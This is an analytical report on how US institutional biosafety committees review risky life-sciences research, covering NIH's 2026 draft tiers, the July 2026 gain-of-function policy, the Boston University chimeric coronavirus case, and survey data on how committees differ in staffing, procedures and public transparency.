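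| III-E | Up to two-thirds of a virus's genome in cell culture; creating transgenic rodents that need only BSL-1 | Committee | On registration, before the committee's review |
| III-F | Exempt work | Nobody, under the Guidelines | At any time |

If an experiment fits III-A, III-B or III-C as well as another class, the rules for III-A, III-B or III-C apply. An experiment that fits both III-F and either III-D or III-E is exempt. NIH itself sets the containment conditions for III-A and III-B experiments, which also need the committee's approval.

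Some III-D work also goes to NIH. The agency sets containment case by case for "restricted" agents, such as certain poxviruses, and normally has to approve any departure from the levels in the Guidelines. The exceptions demand a lot of the committee. For example, influenza viruses with a minority of genes from dangerous H5N1 strains belong in an enhanced BSL-3 laboratory, but a committee may lower the level to BSL-2 once the strain is excluded from the federal select agent rules. NIH tells the committee to consider whether the virus grows more poorly and causes milder disease than its parent in at least two animal models, and offers to put members in touch with influenza experts.

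A committee can also, on its own initiative, ask NIH to decide whether a drug-resistance experiment belongs in III-A, or consult the agency about an experiment outside that class that still raises "important public health issues". Such referrals depend on the committee recognising a hard case. If the investigator and the committee both put an experiment in the wrong class, NIH has no routine way to notice, because III-D registrations stay at the institution.

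### The three tiers of the 2026 draft

In its draft policy, NIH proposes to replace the six classes with three tiers.

| Who must approve | Examples |
|---|---|
| NIH and the committee | Emerging, novel or zoonotic agents (those that may pass from animals to people) with no risk group or containment level in the federal safety manual; first requests to lower containment for risk group 3 or 4 agents, or to take gene-drive organisms below BSL-2 |
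| The full committee | Unmodified agents in risk groups 3 and 4; most genetically modified cells, viruses and organisms; prions; toxins on the select agent list |
| A single member or subgroup | Unmodified agents in risk group 2; modified agents in risk group 1; well-characterised cell lines; certain low-risk vectors; minor amendments |

Decisions about several kinds of work would move from the committee to NIH. A committee could no longer set the containment level for a new agent that the federal manual does not classify. It would have to petition NIH, describing the agent and the planned experiments and attaching its own risk assessment, and wait for an answer. Review of unmodified pathogens would also become mandatory.

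The draft also counts passaging as genetic modification. Passaging means growing a virus in a series of animals or cell cultures so that it adapts to them. It can change a virus as much as deliberate engineering does, but it needs no recombinant DNA. Under the draft, a strain adapted to mice by passaging would be a genetically modified virus, and a new project using it would normally go to the full committee.

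Work now in III-E would face slightly more review. It can currently begin on the day it is registered, but the draft allows no covered work to do so, and at least one committee member would have to approve it first. It is less clear what would happen to work that is now exempt. The draft has no list of exemptions like III-F, although it covers only research with a "known or potential risk to human health". It puts modified risk group 1 agents in the lowest tier, but it also defines a biological agent as something that causes human disease, which risk group 1 organisms do not. The draft therefore leaves unclear whether a biologist who clones genes in harmless *E. coli*, and now files nothing, would need a committee member's approval. If she would, NIH would be adding paperwork to some of the safest research it covers.

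The main change in the other direction would let a single member or subgroup review projects, which NIH says the current Guidelines do not permit. Something similar already happens at an NIH committee in Maryland, where the biological safety officer gives preliminary approval to some registrations between meetings, including one that combined III-E and exempt work (NIH (2026) lists them in the February minutes). The rules allow this because such work doesn't need approval in advance. The draft would make one person's approval final for a much wider range of projects. That member could still send a project to the full committee, which would hear of each approval immediately and receive a full report at its next meeting.

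Committees would also be able to lower containment for risk group 2 agents without asking NIH. For agents in risk groups 3 and 4, NIH would decide the first request and publish the result, and other committees could then approve the same reduction themselves. The funder's experts would concentrate on new questions, and a small college could use an answer that a large university had obtained. The risk is that a committee applies NIH's decision to an experiment that differs in some important way.

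The draft's list of research that needs NIH approval omits drug-resistance experiments and the cloning of potent toxin genes, the two main kinds of work that now go to the agency under III-A and III-B. NIH's comparison of the old and new texts does not mention this change. The list follows the word "including", so NIH may not intend it to be complete. Read literally, though, the draft would leave both kinds of work to the committee and end the public comment period for drug-resistance experiments. A separate federal policy, issued in July 2026, would apply to some of this work, but it covers different questions from a biosafety review.

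The draft would also change which clinical trials committees review. They now review all human gene transfer trials. The draft would limit this mainly to trials of products that can replicate, integrate into a patient's DNA or be shed into the environment, and to trials using riskier delivery methods. It would add trials that deliberately expose volunteers to unmodified pathogens in risk group 2 or above.

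### What the committee does not decide

The committee judges whether a laboratory can do an experiment safely. The criteria in the Guidelines cover infection, accidental release and containment, but not whether the knowledge is worth the risk. If the laboratory, staff and precautions are adequate, the committee has no grounds to refuse an experiment, even one it thinks is pointless.

One argument for this division of labour is that the funding agency's scientific reviewers already judge the value of a proposal and can compare it with others from around the country. A local committee lacks their range of expertise and doesn't see the competing applications, and its members would be passing judgement on their own colleagues' careers. But the division also means that scientific reviewers assess the benefit without the committee's risk assessment, and the committee assesses the risk without knowing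 how much the benefit matters. This hardly matters for ordinary work, because good containment makes the risk very small, but it matters a great deal for the few experiments in which one failure could start an epidemic.

Containment does even less to prevent misuse. Suppose a team finds a way to make a virus resist every available drug, works flawlessly at BSL-3 and publishes the method. Nobody in the laboratory falls ill, so the biosafety review has met its aim, but anyone who can read the paper can now learn how to make the virus resistant.

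In practice, committees often ask about misuse, usually to decide whether someone else should review the project. The Montana committee discussed it for all three amendments. The San Diego minutes record whether a project belongs to either of two categories of high-risk research. The 2026 draft would require members to be able to identify biosecurity measures "when appropriate", but it gives them no test for deciding whether research is too dangerous to do or publish.

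Federal policy therefore addresses misuse separately. A 2012 policy covered the agencies that fund dual-use research, and a 2014 policy required research institutions to review such work through an institutional review entity. This entity may be the biosafety committee or a separate panel. From 2017, the federal health department also had a framework for central review of proposals likely to create enhanced pandemic pathogens.

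### Boston University's chimeric coronavirus

In 2022, an experiment at Boston University satisfied every local reviewer but still surprised its federal funder. Researchers at the university's National Emerging Infectious Diseases Laboratories attached the spike protein of the omicron variant to the original strain of SARS-CoV-2. They wanted to know how far the spike, which the virus uses to enter cells, explained omicron's milder disease and its ability to evade immunity. According to Live Science's *Lab-made COVID-19 hybrid sparks controversy*, the hybrid killed 80 per cent of infected mice, while the original strain killed all and omicron killed none.

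Both sides of the dispute that followed could cite these figures. Newspapers compared the hybrid with omicron and reported that scientists had made a deadlier virus. The university compared it with the original strain and said the hybrid was less dangerous, so the work was not gain-of-function research (research that gives an organism new or stronger abilities). The mouse results could not establish what the hybrid would do to people, because the original strain killed every mouse, while the great majority of people who caught it survived.

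The local approvals are fairly well documented. Boston University's *NEIDL Researchers Refute UK Article about COVID Strain* reported approvals from the university's biosafety committee and the Boston Public Health Commission. Becker's Hospital Review's *NIH to probe Boston University's research involving lab-made COVID-19 strain* reported that the team did the work at BSL-3. A spokesperson told CBS News that the commission had approved a protocol the scientists submitted in March 2020. Omicron did not appear until 2021, so that protocol cannot have described this hybrid. The published accounts do not make clear whether the commission later approved an amendment or the original protocol was broad enough to cover new variants.

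The National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, the part of NIH that funded some of the team's research, had not known that the project involved a chimeric virus, and its officials wanted to know why. At the time, any federally funded experiment needed special review if researchers could reasonably anticipate that it would make a dangerous virus more transmissible or deadly, as Popular Science explained. The team's director replied that the team had not needed to report this part of the work because NIH money had not paid for it. He conceded that the rules were unclear and called it "a murky world", according to Offord, in *US Agency to Look into Project on Modified Coronavirus*. On 19 October 2022, NIH was still examining whether the research came under its oversight. It does not appear to have published a conclusion.

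The confusion came partly from two conditions that differed in scope. The NIH Guidelines apply to the whole institution, so the university's committee had to review the hybrid regardless of who paid for it, and it did. The special review depended on how the individual project was funded. If the director was right about the funding, the special review did not apply and the university had done all that the rules required. But that would also mean that a laboratory with federal grants could avoid federal review of its most sensitive experiment by paying for it from another account.

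Gillum and Vogel saw the episode as a sign that both agencies and institutions were struggling to interpret federal guidance. The local reviewers seem to have done their own job. They approved containment for a virus they knew to be dangerous, and no one has reported an accident resulting from their decision. But the funder was asking whether the experiment needed another kind of review before it began, and their approval could not settle that.

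### From the 2024 policy to the July 2026 policy

The White House issued a broader dual-use policy in May 2024, to take effect a year later. It combined oversight of dual-use research with oversight of enhanced pandemic pathogens. COGR, an association that represents research universities on federal grant rules, said the policy "vastly expands" the agents and experiments that need institutional and agency review, and warned of substantial new burdens on researchers and administrators.

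The policy took effect on 6 May 2025, but universities had almost no time to learn how it worked because President Trump signed Executive Order 14292 that same week. The order called for a replacement policy and suspended federally funded research that might count as dangerous gain-of-function work. NIH issued notices in May and June 2025 to carry out the order, including one on terminating or suspending projects, according to NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026).

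The administration released the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, dated 20 July 2026, on 28 July. The policy supersedes those of 2012, 2014, 2017 and 2024, and replaces their reliance on lists of agents with a test based on what the research could produce.

Federal agencies may not fund "dangerous gain-of-function research" anywhere. The definition has two parts, and a project must meet both. The research must seek or achieve one of seven outcomes, or carry a substantial risk of it, and it must also be capable of causing "significant negative societal consequences". The outcomes are:

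- more harmful effects from the agent, which includes the creation of mirror organisms, built from mirror-image versions of life's molecules;
- disruption of immunity or of a vaccine's effectiveness;
- resistance to useful treatments, or evasion of detection;
- greater stability, transmissibility or ability to spread;
- a change in the hosts or tissues the agent can infect;
- greater susceptibility in a human, animal or plant population;
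- the re-creation of an eradicated or extinct agent.

A wider category, "potential" dangerous gain-of-function research, covers work that could lead to one of these outcomes. Agencies may fund it only after a new national panel, the independent third-party review body, has checked that it will not become the prohibited kind. The policy also bars federal money for life sciences research involving countries, institutions or individuals on a list of "entities of concern", and requires a risk assessment before agencies fund certain other research abroad.

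The seven outcomes include a good deal of routine virology, so the phrase about societal consequences matters a great deal. Adapting a virus to mice, for example, changes the hosts it can infect. Creating a strain like the one in Montana would need national review only if experts thought that serious harm to society could follow. The policy excludes outcomes that experts consider technically possible but highly unlikely, which helps, but reasonable experts will still disagree.

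#### Attestations and audits

Every investigator who applies for federal life sciences funding must state in writing whether the project meets either definition. The institution must attest that the investigator's answer is correct, and a designated official must certify the application. If the project may qualify, the investigator and the institutional review entity prepare an initial analysis of risks and benefits. If the agency is considering funding the project, they also prepare a full assessment and a plan to prevent prohibited work. The national panel then makes a recommendation to the agency, within 90 days where practicable. Reviewers at this stage weigh the value of the knowledge against the danger, which the biosafety committee never does.

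The institutional review entity needs at least five members with expertise in the life sciences and no conflicts of interest. The government encourages institutions to include local residents and members of the biosafety committee but does not require either. A biosafety committee must have two members who are not affiliated with the institution. The policy is inconsistent about which institutions need a review entity. One passage refers to those that propose or support research with dangerous potential, and another to all that receive any federal life sciences funding. CITI Program, which trains researchers in compliance, expects that agencies may have to clarify this in their guidance.

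The audit departs most from delegated local review. Investigators have an obvious reason to answer no, since a yes brings more work, months of delay and possibly a ban. The national panel may therefore select negative answers at random and check up to 25 per cent of them each year. This addresses the weakness in NIH's biosafety enforcement, which relies on institutions to report their own failings. But there is no minimum, so the panel could audit very few answers and still comply. An audit of attestations can also catch only what the proposal reveals. If an experiment becomes dangerous later, the government depends on the investigator to stop and report it within 24 hours.

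The new rules carry heavier penalties than the NIH Guidelines. An institution can lose its current funding and become ineligible for federal life sciences money for up to five years, and the government may treat one scientist's violation as the employer's. Compliance is still a condition of funding, but recipients must also confirm that it is "material" to the government's decision to pay them. That wording comes from the False Claims Act, which lets the government sue over false statements made to obtain its money, so a false attestation could now lead to a lawsuit.

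These powers may make investigators more careful, but they may also make them too cautious. With five years of funding at stake, a university lawyer has good reason to send doubtful cases up or to steer scientists away from useful work on vaccines and drug resistance. The policy tells reviewers to weigh how research contributes to medical countermeasures, but how well the panel balances safety against those benefits will depend on its members and workload. The panel is also not fully independent of the funders, because the agencies that pay for the research must set it up and its members will include government officials. NIH describes its reviews as "independent, top-down assessments", but they are less independent of the government than of the universities.

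The deadlines run from 20 July. The agencies have until 18 October 2026 to establish the panel and until 17 November to issue guidance to institutions. Institutions must have their review entities, training and procedures in place by 16 January 2027. None of these deadlines had passed by 7 October. The 2025 suspension of potentially dangerous research continues until an agency has issued its guidance and the review system exists.

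The new policy would only partly resolve a case like Boston University's. The university would have to look for such research, however it was funded, and report it to its main federal funder once a year. But the national panel reviews only projects that agencies are considering funding, so an annual report on privately funded work could arrive after the experiment was over. The policy also does not specify what a hybrid should be compared with when deciding whether it is more harmful, although a study of omicron's spike might fall under the policy anyway because of the spike's effect on immunity.

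The draft biosafety policy might do more, since it defines chimeras as novel agents and applies to all biohazard research at an institution with any NIH funding. If the federal manual had no classification for the hybrid, NIH would have to approve the containment before work began. However, a university could argue that the manual's entry for SARS-CoV-2 was close enough.

#### Computational and AI-enabled work

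Both policies treat designing an organism on a computer differently from making one. The U.S. Government does not prohibit purely computational research, including software that designs new forms of biological agents, unless an entity of concern is involved. The gain-of-function rules apply once a proposal includes plans to physically create or modify the agent. The draft biosafety policy covers only laboratory research, though its examples of novel agents include organisms made by synthetic biology "in conjunction with artificial intelligence".

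Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reported that the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy will convene an interagency group to monitor AI-enabled biology rather than restrict it. There are good reasons to treat it differently, since a design cannot infect anyone, most designs would probably not work, and the same software helps researchers develop vaccines. But the July policy also lists "information hazard", or harm from knowledge itself, among the possible consequences of dangerous research. A working design for a more dangerous virus would be a clear example, and a scientist could produce and publish one without ever proposing to build the virus.

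## How much committees differ in practice

Two committees can set different conditions for the same work without breaking any rule, as UCLA and Mount Sinai do for animals infected with SARS-CoV-2. Committees also differ in resources, such as staff, money and expertise, and in procedures, such as how often they meet and whether anyone inspects the laboratory. People who call the system inconsistent may mean any of these differences. Differences in resources and procedures can be harmless, since a college with three genetic engineering projects needs fewer staff than a university with three hundred. Frequent differences in verdicts on the same protocol would be more worrying, because approval would then depend partly on where a scientist worked. Most of the survey evidence is about resources and procedures.

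The most detailed figures, which are also the oldest, come from GAO's 1987 survey of committee chairs. Its response rate was 84 per cent, which few surveys of the committees have matched. Of the 261 replies, 205 came from what GAO called the public sector, meaning institutions that had to follow the NIH Guidelines, and 56 came from companies. GAO developed the questionnaire through 20 interviews and promised the chairs confidentiality to encourage candid answers. But the answers are self-reports, and practice may have changed in the almost forty years since.

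### Staff, money and expertise

Biosafety staff prepare much of the material that committees review. Gillum and Vogel warned in 2022 that where resources are short, staff may give the committee too little information or inaccurate information. NIH recommends staffing for the committee in its self-assessment tool, but it doesn't require institutions to provide a particular level of support.

Biosafety committees have less staff support than the other local review bodies. According to *The Evolving Landscape of Institutional Biosafety Committees and Biosafety Programs*, a national benchmarking survey in *Applied Biosafety*, 57 per cent of institutions had at least one full-time employee to support the biosafety committee, compared with 86 per cent for animal care committees and 85 per cent for human-subjects review boards. The wider biosafety programme had a full-time employee at 83 per cent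 of institutions, but biosafety officers usually reported to a different administrative unit from the committee.

Some of this gap may reflect workload. In GAO's survey, 40 per cent of public-sector committees had reviewed one to five recombinant DNA proposals in the previous year, and 13 per cent had reviewed none. Only 6 per cent had reviewed more than 50. A committee with five proposals a year hardly needs a full-time administrator. However, most respondents to the benchmarking survey said their committees also reviewed biological hazards that the NIH Guidelines did not cover, so a count of recombinant DNA projects would understate their work.

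Gillum, Tran and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging biosafety and biosecurity gaps*, examined whether oversight varies with staffing. In March and April 2024 they surveyed people affiliated with ABSA International and the contacts that committees had registered with NIH. Of 1,096 people, 541 (49 per cent) answered at least some of the questions, and the researchers analysed responses from the 520 who worked in the United States. Among the 392 who gave the size of their institution's biosafety and biosecurity team, 87 reported one person or nobody, and 137 reported five or more.

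The survey was mainly about dual-use research. The federal policy then in force required institutions to check whether work with 15 listed agents involved any of seven kinds of worrying experiment. Some institutions chose to review other projects too, but this was much less common where one person did all the biosafety work.

| Size of team | Institution does research covered by the dual-use policy | Institution also reviews experiments outside the policy | Average rating of its system for reporting violations (out of 5) |
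|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14% | 20% | 3.32 |
| 2 | 17% | 45% | 3.42 |
| 3 | 21% | 49% | 3.70 |
| 4 | 43% | 66% | 3.77 |
| 5 or more | 56% | 56% | 3.99 |

Gillum and colleagues suggest that larger teams are better equipped for high-risk research, and they describe four people as the optimal size. The first suggestion is plausible, but high-risk research could also be the reason some teams are larger, since a university that takes it on has to hire people to oversee it. The claim about four is weak because only 42 respondents worked at institutions with teams of that size, and the survey did not measure the quality of anyone's reviews. The last column also reflects opinion, since respondents were rating systems at their own workplaces.

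Respondents at universities and colleges also rated the financial support for each kind of oversight from 1 (poor) to 5 (excellent). Support for the select agent programme, which has the force of law, averaged 2.87. Support averaged 2.13 for dual-use oversight and 1.83 for oversight of enhanced pandemic pathogens, both of which were conditions of federal funding. Gillum and colleagues note that the legal mandate may have influenced the ratings. If institutions do pay for their legal duties first, a funder that relies on grant conditions may get a less well-funded review than a regulator would. The ratings are only perceptions, though, and the select agent programme may also have scored higher because it is older and more familiar.

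Extra staff cannot always make up for missing expertise. In 1987 federal agencies expected the committees to play a growing part in reviewing field releases of engineered organisms. GAO found that 45 per cent of chairs thought it important to have a member with a background in ecology, but only one committee had an ecologist among its members from the institution. Forty-five per cent of public-sector chairs thought their committee probably or definitely lacked the expertise to assess the environmental risks. Most did not plan to recruit anyone, because they did not expect to receive a proposal for a field release.

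A committee can get expertise from outside, however. When Zach Adelman chaired the committee at Virginia Tech, he assigned protocols of 50 to 100 pages to members who knew the subject. If nobody at the university had experience with a pathogen or technique, he told Undark, he sent the proposal to someone at another institution. This takes little effort, but it works only if the chair recognises what the committee doesn't know.

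### How committees conduct their reviews

GAO concluded in 1987 that committees generally complied with the parts of the Guidelines it treated as compulsory. Replies to individual questions still varied widely.

| Practice reported to GAO in 1987 | Public sector | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| Full committee had not met to discuss recombinant DNA in two years | 25% | 9% |
| Full committee meetings used for every non-exempt proposal | 32% | 41% |
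| Chair decided alone on at least some non-exempt proposals | 44% | 33% |
| Laboratory inspections used to encourage compliance in the past two years | 61% | 82% |
| Health monitoring for people working with recombinant DNA | 30% | 66% |
| Emergency plans for laboratory accidents | 41% | 73% |
| Containment rules stricter than NIH's | 20% | 50% |

A lack of proposals explains why some committees had not met, but not all. A quarter of public-sector committees had not met in two years, while only 13 per cent had received no proposals in the past year. At least one in ten must therefore have reviewed proposals without a full meeting. Some chairs were also confused about their obligations, with 22 in the public sector, or 11 per cent, believing that their institution followed the Guidelines voluntarily.

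The companies did better mostly on things an employer might do anyway to protect its staff. The Guidelines required universities to have an emergency plan, but health monitoring was discretionary, so a university that lacked monitoring had not broken a rule.

Researchers surveyed hundreds of committees in 2002, 2007 and 2010. According to Undark, many of the committees that replied were not training their members, and many were conducting expedited reviews without the full committee. Both violated NIH's requirements. Undark reported no percentages or response rates, so its account shows that these failures were widespread but not what share of committees had them. Committees that didn't reply may well have been worse than those that did.

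In the talk *A System in Need of Overhaul*, Margaret Race (2008) reached a similar conclusion from four to five years of survey data on hundreds of research institutions. Race, an ecologist who had studied public decisions about high-containment laboratories, described "serious ongoing problems" with compliance and called for NIH's system to be improved quickly or replaced. Her data come from the years when Edward Hammond was collecting committees' minutes, so her findings may not be independent of his.

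In 1987, committee chairs told GAO that they sometimes decided proposals alone, and researchers still found reviews done without the full committee more than twenty years later. The 2026 draft policy would permit some of the practices that counted against committees in the older surveys. Whether expedited review was ever dangerous depends on which projects the committees expedited. It saves everyone time when a chair approves a minor change to work with a harmless bacterium, but it removes the main safeguard against one person's mistake when the chair approves a new project on a serious pathogen.

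Universities' own descriptions show how much procedures still vary. UMass Dartmouth's *IBC Review Procedures* allow officials to approve some registrations and minor revisions through "Non-Committee Review". At the University of South Alabama, the committee is responsible for inspecting registered laboratories every year. According to Oklahoma State University's *Application Review*, the university inspects a laboratory during protocol review if its last inspection report is out of date. A report can stay current for five years at BSL-1 and up to three at BSL-2 and BSL-3. These three universities are illustrations and not a sample, and a longer interval at BSL-1 is a reasonable way to save inspectors' time. At BSL-3, though, a laboratory's staff and equipment could change considerably in three years.

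Many clinical trial sites have registered committees since 2010, so even a careful survey from that year would describe a different population from today's. *A Changing World in Gene Therapy Research* reports that externally administered committees rose from 35 to 60 per cent of all those registered with NIH between 2019 and 2021. A typical registered committee may therefore review a single gene therapy trial at a clinic, while the earlier surveys mostly covered committees that oversaw many laboratories on a campus. An average across all registered committees would not describe either kind well.

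### Research that never reaches the committee

Even a well-run committee cannot review work that investigators do not submit. GAO asked chairs how likely it was that non-exempt recombinant DNA research would take place at their institution without the committee's knowledge. Thirty-five per cent of public-sector chairs and 26 per cent of company chairs thought it at least somewhat likely. These figures reflect the chairs' guesses and do not show how many institutions had unreviewed experiments. They are still worrying, because chairs had little reason to exaggerate a weakness in their own system.

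GAO could also check what chairs knew, because an earlier GAO report had identified 25 universities where, in 1984, at least one researcher was considering a release of recombinant organisms within the next one to five years. In 1987, the chairs at 16 of those universities said that their committees had not reviewed any such proposal and did not expect to in the next two years. Two of the universities had not registered a committee. Some researchers had probably abandoned their plans by then, so some of the 16 committees may have had nothing to review. Still, the responses suggest that many committees had no reliable way to learn what scientists at their own university were planning.

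One of these gaps became public at Montana State University. In June 1987 Gary Strobel, a plant scientist, wanted to test whether an engineered strain of the bacterium *Pseudomonas syringae* could protect elms from Dutch elm disease. An official at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) told him he needed the agency's approval. He applied on 15 June and, without waiting for an answer, treated 14 elms on campus three days later. He asked the university's biosafety committee for approval on 13 July, almost four weeks after the experiment began. It later emerged that he had run similar experiments in four states as early as 1983.

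Montana State did not officially establish its committee until December 1986, although its scientists had been using recombinant DNA for several years. The chairman had written to every department to ask about such projects, but Strobel had not replied, and the committee had no other way to find out. In GAO's survey, the chairman had answered that he did not expect to review any releases in the next two years. Strobel first called his action "civil disobedience", then said he had acted in haste and been wrong. He destroyed the trees on 1 September, and the university's president reprimanded him the next day. The EPA told him any new application would need a co-sponsor and the committee's prior review.

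The case only partly supports the point GAO used it to make. After a hearing, the committee concluded that the NIH Guidelines probably had not applied, because it did not believe that the strain contained recombinant DNA. It thought the EPA's rules on engineered microbial pesticides did apply. So Strobel evaded a federal regulator, but he may not have evaded a review that NIH required. The case does show that the committee depended on investigators to come forward, so it could not have known about the experiment whether or not NIH required a review. The chairman was disappointed by the mild penalties even though the risk was low. He argued that if researchers could skip review whenever they thought an experiment was safe, each of them would decide which experiments needed it.

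The same weakness appeared in the 2010 survey, in which nearly 30 institutions said they had no formal process to make sure that relevant experiments reached the committee. A university can address this fairly cheaply by checking grant applications or orders for biological materials against the committee's registrations. Neither check would catch everything, but either would let the committee find projects that investigators had not mentioned.

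### Whether committees reach the same verdict

None of these surveys had several committees judge the same protocol, so they cannot show how often verdicts differ. GAO did ask chairs about the outcomes of their reviews. In the public sector, 81 per cent of chairs said their committee approved proposals without changes more than half the time, and 93 per cent said it rarely or never refused one. Most committees seldom asked for more containment than the Guidelines specified, but 19 per cent of public-sector committees and 36 per cent of company committees had done so for more than a small share of their proposals.

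These figures could mean that some committees were stricter than others, or that some received more hazardous or less carefully written proposals. The low refusal rate is also ambiguous. A committee would approve nearly everything if it was undemanding, if its staff corrected problems before the vote, or if investigators knew what it expected.

More recent evidence suggests that people apply the same federal definition differently. In the 2024 survey, respondents from at least 49 institutions said their workplace did research on enhanced pandemic pathogens. Gillum and colleagues compared this with federal records, in which only three institutions had submitted such research to the Department of Health and Human Services for review. They offer three possible explanations: respondents read the definition more broadly than the department did, most of the work had no federal funding and so did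 not need the review, or the department was missing most of it.

The survey's wording may account for part of the difference. The survey asked about research that "may generate" an enhanced pandemic pathogen, which could include projects where that outcome was possible but unlikely. Even so, the gap between 49 and three is very large. If the first explanation is right, whether a project is referred to the federal government depends heavily on who at the university reads the definition. That would be the kind of inconsistency that matters here, although it concerns a different review from the biosafety committee's decision on containment.

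Some differences between committees' decisions are legitimate. Gillum and Vogel (2026), in *Repositioning Biosafety From a Compliance Burden to National Strategic Infrastructure*, argue that biological risk depends on the particular organism, method, building and staff, and that people at the institution understand these better than distant officials. One committee might reasonably require extra respiratory protection because its animal rooms have older ventilation. But they also blame unstable, overly broad and ambiguous rules, which institutions interpret differently. Clearer rules would reduce this second kind of variation, but could make matters worse if they also stopped committees from responding to local conditions.

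An experiment could test whether local facilities explain the differences between committees. Researchers could remove the names from a set of real protocols, attach the same laboratory description to each, and send them to several committees. If the committees still chose different biosafety levels, local facilities could not be the reason. The direction of the differences would also matter, because a committee that asks for more than the federal minimum may waste time and money, while one that accepts less is approving work that NIH considers unsafe under those conditions.

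### From poor procedure to poor safety

GAO called the safety record of recombinant DNA research exemplary, but added that the record did not necessarily reflect how well committees had followed the Guidelines. Many scientists thought the technique itself carried little risk. If they were right, there would have been few accidents even where a committee did nothing, so a good record proves very little about the quality of review. A lapse such as a missing training course does not prove that anyone was in danger either, and GAO avoided concluding that institutions with badly run committees had more dangerous laboratories.

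The committee is also only one of several safeguards. Chamberlain, Burnett and colleagues (2009), in *Biosafety Training and Incident-reporting Practices in the United States*, asked biosafety professionals 51 questions in June 2008. The answers suggested that nearly all the scientists, staff and students in BSL-2 and BSL-3 laboratories had to take biosafety training. So an institution could fail to train its committee members, as surveys of that period found many did, and still train the people who handled the pathogens. Training those people probably does more to prevent needle pricks than training the committee.

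Researchers lack the data to compare accident rates at institutions with strong and weak committees. *The Biosafety Research Road Map* notes that few countries require laboratories to report infections and other incidents, and that the legal requirement in the United States covers select agents. NIH's incident reports are no substitute, because incidents may be under-reported.

Better reporting alone would not make the comparison fair. In the 2024 survey, institutions with larger biosafety teams were more likely to do high-risk research, and their staff rated their reporting systems more highly. Such an institution would probably record more accidents than a small college with no reporting system, so a simple count could make it look more dangerous even if its laboratories were better run. Researchers would need to allow for the amount and type of work at each institution and for differences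 in how readily people report accidents. Serious accidents are also rare, so even decades of data might not show whether a committee had helped prevent them.

Gillum and Vogel also point out that institutions cannot count the accidents that biosafety prevents, and that existing systems often fail to capture near misses. The white paper draws on the 2024 survey, several workshops and a two-day meeting of biosafety professionals in March 2026, so it is not independent of the earlier work. Its contributors also have a professional interest in its proposal to give biosafety a larger role in research decisions. But they know the work firsthand, and some of what they report is unflattering to their profession.

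They say, for example, that significant risks often arise between formal checks. After the committee has approved a protocol, the laboratory may scale up the experiment, replace its staff or change its equipment, and many institutions have limited means of checking that the work still matches the protocol. They also describe biosafety staff who soften or delay a warning because they fear damaging their relationships or losing influence. A committee could have both problems while following every procedural rule, and a survey of how often it met or whether it kept minutes would not reveal them.

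Pressure for better compliance could even make safety worse. Gillum and Vogel argue that when rules are uncertain, institutions start to choose what they can defend to an inspector over what best controls the hazard. Staff time is limited, so documenting harmless experiments takes time away from BSL-3 laboratories. They don't measure how often this happens, and the opposite failure, too little oversight, is at least as well documented. Some committees barely met, and some institutions had no process for finding relevant work.

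Some procedural failures are therefore much stronger evidence of poor safety than others. Even without accident statistics, it is clear that a committee cannot correct a dangerous plan if it never receives the plan or exists only on paper. It is much less clear that safety suffers when an institution inspects a BSL-1 laboratory every five years instead of annually, or when one qualified member approves a minor amendment. Surveys that count all of these as departures from good practice can identify institutions that need a closer look, but they cannot rank institutions by safety.

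## What the public can see of the committees' work

Most of the survey evidence comes from people describing their own institutions. Outsiders who want to check it rely mainly on the minutes of committee meetings, which the NIH Guidelines require institutions to give to anyone who asks. Institutions must also release the list of members and the biographies they have sent to NIH. NIH encourages institutions to let the public attend committee meetings "when possible and consistent with protection of privacy and proprietary interests", but does not require it.

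Few institutions took up the suggestion. In 1987 GAO found that 9 per cent of public-sector committees encouraged open meetings and that no company committee did. It also found that 54 per cent of chairs doubted that unaffiliated members were a valuable way to tell the community about the research. More than thirty years later, Undark asked Zach Adelman, the former chair of Virginia Tech's committee, about NIH's hopes for public participation. "I don't think that mission that NIH had in mind is fulfilled anywhere," he said.

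### The 2004 requests for minutes

In January 2004, Edward Hammond tested the right to minutes across the country by faxing committees at universities, institutes, government laboratories and companies. He asked for the minutes of their last two meetings and asked whether they were registered to handle select agents. Hammond ran the Sunshine Project, a group he had founded with a German colleague in 1999 to campaign against biological weapons. He later told Undark that he had been looking for information about bioweapons, not for faults in the committees.

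*Biosafety Committees Come Under Scrutiny* (Field, 2005), an article in the Chronicle of Higher Education, reports that biosafety officers and university lawyers debated on mailing lists whether to answer. One officer vowed to reply "when and only when directed by the NIH to do so". Responses came from 82 per cent of public universities, 79 per cent of private ones and 45 per cent of biotechnology companies. But only two-thirds of the public universities and 57 per cent of the private ones sent minutes that showed a committee reviewing research.

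Published accounts give different totals for the survey. Undark reports 390 letters, while *Too much secrecy in biosafety oversight, report finds*, an autumn 2004 article in the UCSD Guardian, a student newspaper, says the Sunshine Project assessed 439 committees. The group may have contacted more committees after the first round of faxes, but neither account explains the difference. Field's figure of 218 covers only colleges and universities, so it fits either total. The student newspaper also reported the group's verdict that fewer than 5 per cent of committees offered an "adequate" level of public oversight. That is much harsher than the response rates would suggest, and it depends on the group's own standard of adequacy.

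The individual replies are more informative. Tulane University had no minutes to send because its committee had worked by telephone and email until 2004. The Medical College of Wisconsin said its committee had reviewed 222 protocols in three and a half years, but its only record of them was the approval letters. Rockefeller University counted 161 reviews and produced one set of minutes. At the University of Hawaii, the biosafety officer sent minutes of two meetings and later admitted he had written them from memory for the Sunshine Project. Committee members at some of these universities may well have read the protocols carefully, but outsiders had no way to tell.

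On 3 May 2004, Hammond asked NIH to suspend payments to nine institutions that had not replied. Eleven days later NIH sent every committee a memorandum, *Minutes of Institutional Biosafety Committee Meetings* (Patterson, 2004), saying it was responding to "a number of queries". NIH said minutes should record the major points of discussion and the reasons for decisions, but need not attribute remarks to individuals. It took "the public" to mean everyone, including organisations and people from other states. Institutions could charge enough to cover their costs, but generally should not make people travel to a reading room, as Washington University in St. Louis had proposed to Hammond. They could black out private or proprietary information if they did so "judiciously and consistently".

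The requests and the memorandum led some committees to start meeting in person. Tulane and Rockefeller told the Chronicle that theirs had done so after the new guidance, and the Medical College of Wisconsin planned its first face-to-face meeting for May 2005. By then NIH had not penalised any university or cut its funding. Failing to meet in person was a basic fault, but it took a campaigner's public requests to find it.

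### Matching minutes to federal grants

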